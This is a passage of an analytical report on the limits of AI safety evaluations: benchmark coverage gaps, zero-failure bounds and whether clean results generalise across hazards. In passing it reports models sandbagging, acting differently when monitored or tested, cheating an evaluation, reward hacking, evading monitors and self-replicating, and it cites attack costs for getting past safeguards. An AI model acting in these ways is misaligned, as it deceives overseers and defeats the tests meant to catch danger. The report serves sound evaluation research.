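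Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks give contradictory results. Their measure of agreement, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.10. I put less weight on that figure than they do, because one of the other two benchmarks gave ten of the twelve models a score of exactly zero, which leaves almost nothing to rank, and AgentHarm contributed only 50 tasks per model. It also isn't a contradiction for a model to refuse to help criminals and still fall for hidden instructions. The individual reversals are more persuasive, because they are large and show how little a reader could have guessed about one score from the other.

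Release deadlines also affect which tests get run. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection shared with other testers, which limits how much they can run. If five tests took 1, 2, 3, 10 and 15 days and had to run one after another, a team with 31 days could finish them all, but a team with 6 days could finish only the first three. Slower tests are more likely to need experts or human volunteers, so time pressure tends to remove tests for the hazards that were already hard to measure.

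Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or the company's own tests. Earlier access would give testers more time to finish slow tests, although they would be examining a model that was still changing.

### Mostly risks that researchers already understand

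The review by Yu and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure how the choice of tests skews the picture of risk. They searched the main machine-learning, language and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They coded the benchmarks in batches, stopped seeing new patterns after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They sorted the benchmarks by whether researchers were aware of the risk and whether they understood it.

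| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks, tested with cases chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Known unknowns | Risks that researchers expect but do not fully understand, such as new ways round a model's refusals | 33 | 16% |
| Unknown knowns | Problems well documented elsewhere that safety testers overlook | 5 | 2% |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | 1% |

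The last row is a weaker criticism than it appears, because writing a benchmark normally requires an idea of what to ask, and by then the risk is no longer completely unforeseen. The two exceptions used open-ended methods: one had language models write the tests, and the other let several AI agents interact. The third row is a more serious criticism. Researchers have known for years that a model can fail when its inputs differ from its training data, so safety testers did not need to discover the problem before testing for it.

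These shares are rough. Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks until no new patterns appeared, which is a good way to find the kinds that exist but a poor way to estimate how common each kind is, and they describe their counts as indicative. They also included fairness and privacy in their definition of safety, and their search could find only published work. A count of tests for catastrophic hazards alone, including private tests, might give quite different shares.

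They also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34%, come with a statement of what they leave out. This bears more directly on false assurance, because a reader has to work out the gaps in the other 138 from the test itself, which is hard for someone who has only seen the score.

### What the zeros in a question count mean

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities that the EU's Code of Practice lists as sources of systemic risk. On a sample of 597 questions, the model agreed fairly closely with expert labels (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

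The questions were spread very unevenly across topics. About 105,000 related to the tendency to make things up and 56,000 to discriminatory bias, but only 31 related to offensive cyber capabilities and 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. None related to evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

Large counts in this study can be as misleading as small ones. Prandi and colleagues add up related categories and report that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation. Nearly all of those questions are about false statements and bias, and only 642 of the 171,846 (about 0.4%) concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Many of the false-statement questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, because any wrong answer to a factual question counted as making something up. Similarly,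 most of the questions under "misalignment" test knowledge of ethical theories.

Even a perfect match between questions and hazards would not measure the risk. Each hazard needs enough good questions, and a worse hazard doesn't need more of them. If a model fails half the questions on a topic, and the questions are a random sample of that topic, 100 questions measure its failure rate to within about 10 percentage points. Using 10,000 narrows that to about 1 point. The extra 9,900 questions provide no information about any other hazard, so their share of the total hardly matters. With 17 questions the margin is about 24 points, which is too wide to be much use, and with none there is no estimate. The very small counts are therefore the main finding here, and each hazard's share of the questions matters little.

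The small counts depend on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues included. All six consist of questions with set answers, a format that can't test self-replication. They left out coding benchmarks, although coding ability matters for both cyberattack and AI research. They also left out a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, although it appeared in their own survey of developers' documents and both OpenAI and Anthropic had used it. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but reply that the public can't hold anyone to account on the basis of tests it can't see. That is a fair point about public evidence, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that "we are not testing for" these capabilities.

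Tests for all three of the missing capabilities now exist. Li and colleagues catalogue several:

- RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, including copying out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and setting the copy up on other computers.
- AgentMisalignment tests whether agents avoid oversight, resist shutdown or deliberately underperform.
- SHADE-Arena gives an agent a hidden harmful task and tests whether it can finish the task while appearing harmless to a monitor.

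Tong and colleagues cite a report in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed models for uncontrolled autonomous AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both include AI research in their frameworks. The gap that Prandi and colleagues found was in the general benchmarks that developers often quote, and a reader who sees only those scores learns nothing about loss of control.

### One framework against 24 kinds of risk

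Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2025 framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects more than 1,600 risks from academic papers and reports and sorts them into 24 subdomains. The framework calls for some evaluation in 3 subdomains, some research without regular evaluation in another 3, and neither in the remaining 18. There are gaps even within the 3 that get some evaluation. For instance, the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons includes high-yield explosives and lethal autonomous weapons, but the framework doesn't call for evaluation or research on either.

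The figure of 3 out of 24 subdomains, or 12.5%, depends heavily on how the repository divides up risks. It puts cyberattack and every sort of weapon into a single subdomain, while discrimination and toxic content have three. If that single subdomain were split into cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological, explosive and autonomous weapons, there would be 30 subdomains, and OpenAI's framework would call for evaluation in 5 of them. The share would rise to 17% without OpenAI running any extra tests.

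Some of the gaps in OpenAI's framework are reasonable. A framework for catastrophic harm need not cover unequal performance between groups or the welfare of AI systems, and OpenAI can deal with such matters elsewhere. Coggins and colleagues note that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, false statements, deception and several other problems outside the framework. But those tests lack the framework's guidelines on safeguards for each risk.

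Severity doesn't explain all 18 blanks, which include disinformation and surveillance at scale, the concentration of power, and risks from many AI systems interacting. Any of these could plausibly do enormous damage. Coggins and colleagues object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, new or instantaneous, and they are right at least about measurability. Their count covers only the April 2025 policy. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists manipulation, so a new comparison would probably fill at least one blank.

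### Covered in name

Li and colleagues drew up a similar grid for agents, with 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and ten kinds of risk. Harm from several agents interacting was covered best, as the main subject of nine benchmarks. Memory was the main subject of seven, and autonomy and privacy had six each. No benchmark was mainly about robustness, which here means whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request or when an early mistake carries through a long task. Seven touched on it in passing.

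The grid is largely one person's judgement. The first author made the initial assignments, and three AI models suggested corrections after seeing them. Li and colleagues admit that this process probably overstates the grid's reliability. A zero for robustness may also reflect their definition of it, since a designer could treat robustness as a feature of every good test and never make it the main subject of one.

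Li and colleagues also point out that a category with several benchmarks can still have gaps. Agents can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks they summarise what came before, and the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The paper cites real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. Yet all six memory benchmarks test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information, and none tests whether agents lose instructions in ordinary use. Test conditions are also narrow, with 34 of the 40 benchmarks running in simplified, isolated environments and only one using live systems.

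ForesightSafety Bench tries to fix narrow coverage by testing for more risks. Tong and colleagues divided AI safety into 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech to robots to self-replication, and tested 22 models, though not every model on every part. Their results show how much the choice of test matters, because the same model can do very well on one part and very badly on another. The table shows how often four of the models, all now well behind the frontier, gave an unsafe response.

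| Model | Basic harmful content, asked directly | Ignoring a human's order to stop | Unsafe instructions to a robot | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 5% | 69% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 82% | 13% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2% | 100% | 58% | 29% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 2% | 17% | 68% | 68% |

Judged by the first column alone, all four models look safe and hardly differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no failures there but had the highest failure rate of all 22 models on the robot scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the safest models with robots and one of the worst at stopping when told to.

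Each column comes from a different test with its own cases and scoring, so Claude Haiku 4.5's row doesn't show that robots are its most dangerous use. A 69% failure rate on household accidents may matter less than 12% on catastrophic risks. The robot and catastrophic-risk scenarios were also written descriptions, and a model might act differently with real controls. The evidence is thin for several of the 94 risks. The part on deception and manipulation, for example, included a new set of only 140 cases across seven kinds of behaviour. If they are evenly divided, each kind has 20 cases, and a single answer moves its failure rate by 5 percentage points.

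## What a clean result shows about the hazard that was tested

A perfect score on 20 cases doesn't show much, because a model that passed all 20 could still fail about 14% of the time. The short calculation behind that figure works for any clean result, and it limits what testers can claim about the hazard they tested.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, where a failure is whatever the testers are looking for, such as a harmful answer. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The testers then find the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

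$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean trials, this gives a bound of 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the minimum number of clean trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate.

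Ruling out a rate of 1% or more means that, if the true rate were that high, fewer than 5% of such test runs would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a higher rate seemed before the test.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the calculation to a rule that lets an AI agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. The observed failure rate is zero, but the upper bound is 26%. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would estimate a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the eleventh action fails. All three figures come from the same ten results, so a developer who reports only the zero is reporting the most favorable one.

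A low failure rate can also produce many failures when a model is used often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses times the failure rate, so a 1% rate over a million uses means 10,000 expected failures. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the upper bound down to one expected failure per million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

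If 1% of attempts get past a model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jones and colleagues found a way to get more information from a clean run. A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer from one with no chance. They measured that probability for each query, fitted a line to the ten highest values (on a suitable scale), and extended it to predict the worst queries in a much larger set. They tested the method on Claude models that are now old, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts that accurate are useful as warnings, though rather loose for a guarantee. The method also assumes that later queries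 come from the same source as the test queries.

### When the trials are not independent or representative

Testers often reach a large $n$ by running the same prompts several times, but the repeats may add little. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so on 93 of the 128 tasks the last seven runs had the same result as the first. If 300 clean trials were 30 prompts run ten times each, and the model always responded the same way to a given prompt, the testers would have only 30 independent results, and the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

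The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the uses that matter. Safety testers rarely sample at random, and usually choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble. If these prompts are harder than real requests, the real failure rate may be well below the bound. But if they are familiar attacks that the developer has already trained the model to resist, the real rate may be far above it. Testers cannot tell from the formula which case they are in.

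In Gaikwad's language test, 9.3% of replies to prompts in the languages other than English were unsafe. If 30% of harmful requests came in those languages, the overall failure rate would be about 2.8%, nearly three times the bound from 300 clean English prompts.

Supervision can also make a sample unrepresentative. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that ten clean approvals bound an agent's failure rate when a person reviews its actions, but the operator needs to know the rate when no one does.

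Random sampling from real use avoids much of this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows that testers can even use it to put an upper bound on the probability of failure modes they have not yet seen. Before release, though, there may be no real use to sample. A random sample of ordinary use would also contain very few people trying to build a weapon.

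### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the failure rate is at some worrying level $p_u$, and that it is at an acceptable level $p_s$, half as high. The weight of a clean result is the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on that many prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it should barely change anyone's view of which of those two rates is correct.

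Finding a danger counts for more than finding none when the question is whether a model can do something harmful. When the question is how often it does so, Kaur finds that a clean run of 520 is stronger evidence than a single failure if the worrying rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if the rate is below that.

Larger benchmarks are not a realistic answer for sufficiently rare harms. Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and calculates that a clean result then cannot shift the odds by even a factor of two if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for any hazard with a rate below that, but doesn't say that biological or chemical weapons are such hazards, because nobody has good estimates of their rates.

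The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other answers in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. Testers who count borderline answers will get fewer clean results, but each one will be evidence against more kinds of failure.

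### Tests that miss what is there

So far, "failure" has meant a failure that the testers noticed. If the test catches a share $s$ of real failures, the bound on the real failure rate becomes about $3/(sn)$. For example, if the test catches half of them, a real failure rate of 2% is still possible after 300 clean trials.

Testers can estimate a test's sensitivity by trying it on known cases. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with an automated monitor that looks for models cheating in evaluations, checking it against examples that people had identified. AISI still reports its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Known cases also tend to be easier to spot, so a sensitivity estimate based on them will probably be too high.

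A broken test has no sensitivity. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that no model could solve because of an accidental misconfiguration. AISI discovered the mistake after the attempts of a model under test to cheat set off a security alert. If the model had been less persistent, its failure to solve the task could have looked like a clean result.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build a formal model of how testers can miss a capability threshold. They put danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. The model's true level is $y_t$, and the testers report $\hat{y}$, the highest level at which any test detected danger. There are no false alarms, so the reported level can never exceed the true one. The function $r(u)$ is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $u$. Bova and colleagues call it "test sensitivity",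 but it is a rate per level, so unlike a probability it can be greater than 1. The chance that the testers report level $y$ or lower is

$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral is the expected number of detections between $y$ and the true level. If $y$ is the capability threshold, the formula gives the chance that a model has crossed it unnoticed. The formula is closely related to the zero-failure bound because testers need about three expected detections above the threshold to cut the chance of a miss to 5%.

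Suppose the threshold is level 5 and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level. The tests would fail to detect that a level 6 model has crossed the threshold 61% of the time. For a level 10 model, they would fail only 8% of the time, because a more dangerous model gives them more chances to detect something. Suppose instead that the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests and the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing even the level 10 model rises to 41%. Bova and colleagues report the same change, from just under 10% to 40%.

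A clean result is therefore weakest as evidence when a model has only just crossed the threshold, which is when a warning would be most useful. Tests above the threshold also matter because they give evaluators another chance to catch what earlier tests missed. The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say detection rates are hard to work out for real evaluations. Real hazards also don't fit neatly on one scale.

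### Weak elicitation and recognised tests

Bova and colleagues treat the reported level as a lower bound on the true one. In their model, when the rate $r$ is constant, the average gap between the two levels settles at about $1/r$, or two levels at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary capability scores are similarly lower bounds, because they measure what a model did with the testers' prompts, tools and time, and someone else may get better results from the same model.

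In a hypothetical example, one team gives a model ten dangerous tasks with a plain prompt and a single attempt at each, and it completes 2. A second team adds software tools and allows ten attempts at each task, and the model completes 5. A third also gives it extra training, and it completes 7. If the capability threshold is 6, the first two teams would report that the model is below it. All three teams started with the same model, and a well-resourced attacker with access to its weights could copy the third team's training. The tools available to attackers also improve after release, so a bound that was close to what attackers could achieve on release day may later be too low.

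A model may also deliberately underperform in a test. AISI's December 2025 report found that models could do this when told to, but found no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A year later, AISI reported that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

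Test recognition does a different kind of damage from a small sample, because more trials don't repair it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a 25% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well throughout (again, invented numbers). After a clean run of any length, the chance that the model is dangerous cannot fall below

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80} \approx 5.9\%$$

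The first few hundred trials might bring the figure close to 5.9%, and the next million would leave it there. More generally, Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that choice limits what all the trials together can reveal. To lower the figure further, testers have to make the model less likely to recognise a test, for instance by making tests look more like real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

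### From refusal rates to real use

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment to make these rates say more about real use:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is how often people make that kind of request. Yu and colleagues took it from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and combined it with the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model.

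| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about 4 percentage points apart, but the model would let through nearly ten times as many sexual requests because people make so many more of them. (The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results of these two rows. Anyone who multiplies the numbers as printed gets about 1,500 per million for violence and 9,000 for sexual content, which match neither printed result. The appendix has the rows the right way round.)

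The formula measures exposure but not severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content is the worst of the four. A rare request for help with a weapon could matter more than every row in the table. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat is a biased sample.

Developers who apply the formula to a clean result should enter the upper bound on the failure rate rather than zero. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm request in the same data, so its calibrated frequency comes out as zero. The published scores suggest that there were about 90 such requests. If so, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3.3%, and multiplying by the prevalence gives up to 16 unrefused requests per million.

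### Right once and right every time

A model can score well on a single try and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

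Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the drop is probably larger than it would be on a random set of easy questions. The tests also measure accuracy rather than safety, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may be a poor guide to how consistently models refuse harmful requests in text.

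A safeguard has to hold every time, while a dangerous capability may need to work only once. If a model refuses 97% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 26% chance of getting through at least once. If testers give a model one attempt at a dangerous task and it fails, they have learned little about whether it would succeed for someone who can try all week. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the five best models got every family right at least once when given four attempts.

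### What a well-designed clean result can establish

Clean results can still be useful. If testers draw 300 independent requests at random from the intended use, check them with a sensitive test and find no failures, they can reasonably conclude that the failure rate is below about 1% for that model, with those safeguards, in that use. For a common and fairly minor harm, that may be enough for a developer.

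A better test can also provide stronger evidence than a larger one. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. A clean result on a benchmark that distinguishes a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% rate would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But if the team also breaks 90% of safe models, its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is safe. Developers therefore need to know how their testers perform against both safe and dangerous models, but a published attack success rate usually covers only one model.

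Testers can sometimes rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold without running the dangerous task. Suppose a model can't carry out a research project lasting several weeks unless it can first complete a hard one-day programming task. The testers give it good tools, expert prompting and 60 independent attempts at one-day tasks, and it fails them all. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is then about 5%. The same bound applies to the longer project, because the model can't complete the project without also succeeding at the shorter task.

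The argument that a model can't do a dangerous task because it fails a shorter one depends on the shorter task being necessary. It isn't necessary if a person or another program could supply the missing step. The test also has to allow as many retries as the model would get in the real project, and the model has to be trying. If those conditions hold, failure on an easy prerequisite is much better evidence of inability than failure on the dangerous task itself, because a model can fail a long task for many reasons that somebody could quickly fix. Inability arguments in safety cases often rely on this reasoning.

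Testing for prerequisites can set an upper bound on a model's abilities only while models still fail those tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set such a bound quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set a bound. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But that judgement rested partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

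## What a clean result shows about hazards that were not tested

Even if METR had set a firm upper bound on Mythos 5's research abilities, that bound alone would not have shown that the model was harmless in chemistry. That conclusion would also require assuming that models weak in research tend to be weak in chemistry. Every inference from a tested hazard to an untested one depends on an assumption of this kind, which people can easily make without noticing.

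### Ten hazards and three tests

An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption matters. A model might pose any of ten hazards, each with a 10% chance of being present. Evaluators test for three of them, and all three results are clean. Each test has a sensitivity of 0.9, so if the hazard is present, the test has a 10% chance of missing it. The tests never produce false positives.

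Suppose the hazards are independent, so that the presence of one has no bearing on the others. Before testing, the chance that at least one is present is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

For each tested hazard, there was a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance that it was present and the test missed it, and a 0.9 chance that it was absent. A clean result therefore cuts its probability from 10% to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. The seven untested hazards stay at 10% each, so the chance that at least one of the ten is present is now

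$$1 - \left(\frac{0.90}{0.91}\right)^{3} \times 0.9^{7} \approx 54\%$$

Even perfect versions of the same three tests would lower the figure only to 52%, because the seven untested hazards account for that much on their own. Clean results from the imperfect test on all ten hazards would lower it to about 10%.

Now suppose instead that the model has either all ten hazards or none. The chance that at least one is present starts at 10%. If the hazards were present, all three tests must have missed them, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001 if the tests make their errors independently. The chance after three clean results is then

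$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1^{3}}{0.1 \times 0.1^{3} + 0.9} \approx 0.01\%$$

The remaining risk is almost 5,000 times higher under independence, although the test results are identical.

The chance also depends on whether the tests' errors are independent. If a dangerous model that recognises one test would recognise all three and behave well in each, passing all three provides no more evidence than passing one, and the chance falls only to 1.1%.

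Real hazards probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose one model in ten is highly capable and has a 55% chance of posing each hazard, while the others have a 5% chance. Each hazard is still 10% likely overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05). Three clean results make it less likely that the tested model is highly capable, and the chance of at least one hazard falls from 46% to 32%.

| Assumption about the ten hazards | Chance of at least one, before testing | After three clean results |
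|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 54% |
| Partly linked through general capability | 46% | 32% |
| All or none, with shared test errors | 10% | 1.1% |
| All or none, with independent test errors | 10% | 0.01% |

A little doubt about whether hazards occur together removes most of the reassurance from a clean result. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the hazards are either all present or all absent, and 10% sure that they are independent, should still put the chance of an untested hazard at about 4.6% after a clean result. That is roughly 400 times the figure for someone who is certain that the hazards occur together.

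### Reasons for and against a link

The main argument for a link between tested and untested hazards is that many specific capabilities depend on general ability. To help with either a biological or a chemical weapon, a model must be able to read technical papers, plan a long series of steps and notice mistakes. A model that fails easy biology tasks may well fail hard chemistry tasks for the same reasons.

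This argument works well for weak models but is much less useful for a frontier model, because the developer already knows from ordinary benchmarks that the model is highly capable. In the partly linked example, clean results reduce the risk from untested hazards only by making it less likely that the model is capable. If the evaluators already know it is capable, each untested hazard has a 55% chance of being present, however many other hazards test clean.

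If a link between hazards makes clean results reassuring about untested hazards, it also makes a positive result a reason for concern about them. In the same example, with the model's general ability unknown, three clean results lower the probability of each untested hazard from 10% to about 6%, while a single positive result raises it to about 33%. A developer who treats clean results as reassurance about every hazard, but a positive result as an isolated problem, is applying the assumption that hazards are linked inconsistently.

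However, a model's abilities can be uneven. A developer can remove virology papers from the training data but leave the chemistry in, or train a model heavily on code. Tools have a similar effect, since software for designing molecules greatly improves a model's chemistry but adds nothing to its skill at persuasion.

Safeguards are the clearest case, because developers build many of them for one domain. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens has no effect on a request for malware. Protection can also vary between versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with several configurations of its safeguards before its November release. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them in a similar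 setup. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. A tester who assumed that the new model had inherited the old one's refusals would have been wrong about the early version, though the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so ordinary users had protection either way.

Results for two hazards may come from different configurations. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's published cyber results come from a special form of access, not the default production configuration. A reader who compares those results with a biology result from the default configuration is also comparing two configurations.

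### The evidence from capability scores

Models that score well on one ordinary capability benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated). The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

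*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar result in a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, and that adjusting for date cut the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to just under 60%. A substantial link remains, but Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may give conflicting results for models released around the same time, and a release decision usually concerns one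 new model among close competitors. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.47 among models whose scores are half as spread out.

The general pattern has exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one dimension explains 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models, but HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, have a correlation of only 0.04. Some pairs of benchmarks in that analysis share as few as five models, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a weaker second dimension, which reflects being good at acting as an agent but bad at vision and maths. This dimension was only borderline significant, but that sort of specialisation could make a model's result on one hazard a poor guide to its result on another.

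None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability directly. They make it plausible that a model much weaker than other models in biology will also be weaker in chemistry, but they don't show that a model just below a threshold in one field is below the threshold in another.

### Safety scores agree less

The case for a link is weaker for propensity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with methods from educational testing. Across the 134 of 192 models with complete scores, one common factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%.

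Models' scores on two benchmarks that test whether they refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, so a result on one is a good guide to the other. But how strictly a model refused had almost no correlation with its truthfulness (0.01). Stricter models were also more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, so a good score on refusing harmful requests partly predicts a bad score on answering harmless ones.

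The third factor, called contextual harm, is less convincing. The two benchmarks that define it are the only two of the eight scored by a program that looks for set phrases in the reply. The models may resemble each other on these benchmarks partly because of how they word their refusals.

Agreement between benchmarks is lower still for AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2024 and 2025 on carrying out harmful tasks, resisting instructions hidden in data, and recognising unsafe conduct in records of other agents' work. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22 for the 18 models that completed all three. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model from Gaikwad's language test, had the best score of the 18 on harmful tasks and nearly the worst on hidden instructions. It also labelled 96% of the harmless records as unsafe. Its good score on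 harmful tasks may reflect low capability, since that benchmark measures how much of the task an agent completes and gives the same credit to an agent that can't do the task as to one that refuses.

Wang and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.72) between the harmful-task benchmark and a separate test of tricks for getting round refusals. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this result supports inferring from one hazard to another only when the two are closely related. The study also shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

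More recent models show a similar mixture. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past a model's safeguards in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in every domain, with an estimated attack cost above $14,000. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, while one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The consistency of the two stronger models is some evidence that resistance to attack in one domain is linked to resistance in others. However, developers deliberately guard against all of these hazards, so the result is a poor guide to hazards for which nobody has built a safeguard.

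### Comparing hazards in the Frontier Hazard Tracker

The testing company Gray Swan published a larger set of comparisons in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The table gives three scores for three models released in November. The chemical and biological scores are the chance that a single attack attempt gets past the safeguards, and the reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task. Lower scores are better.

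| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

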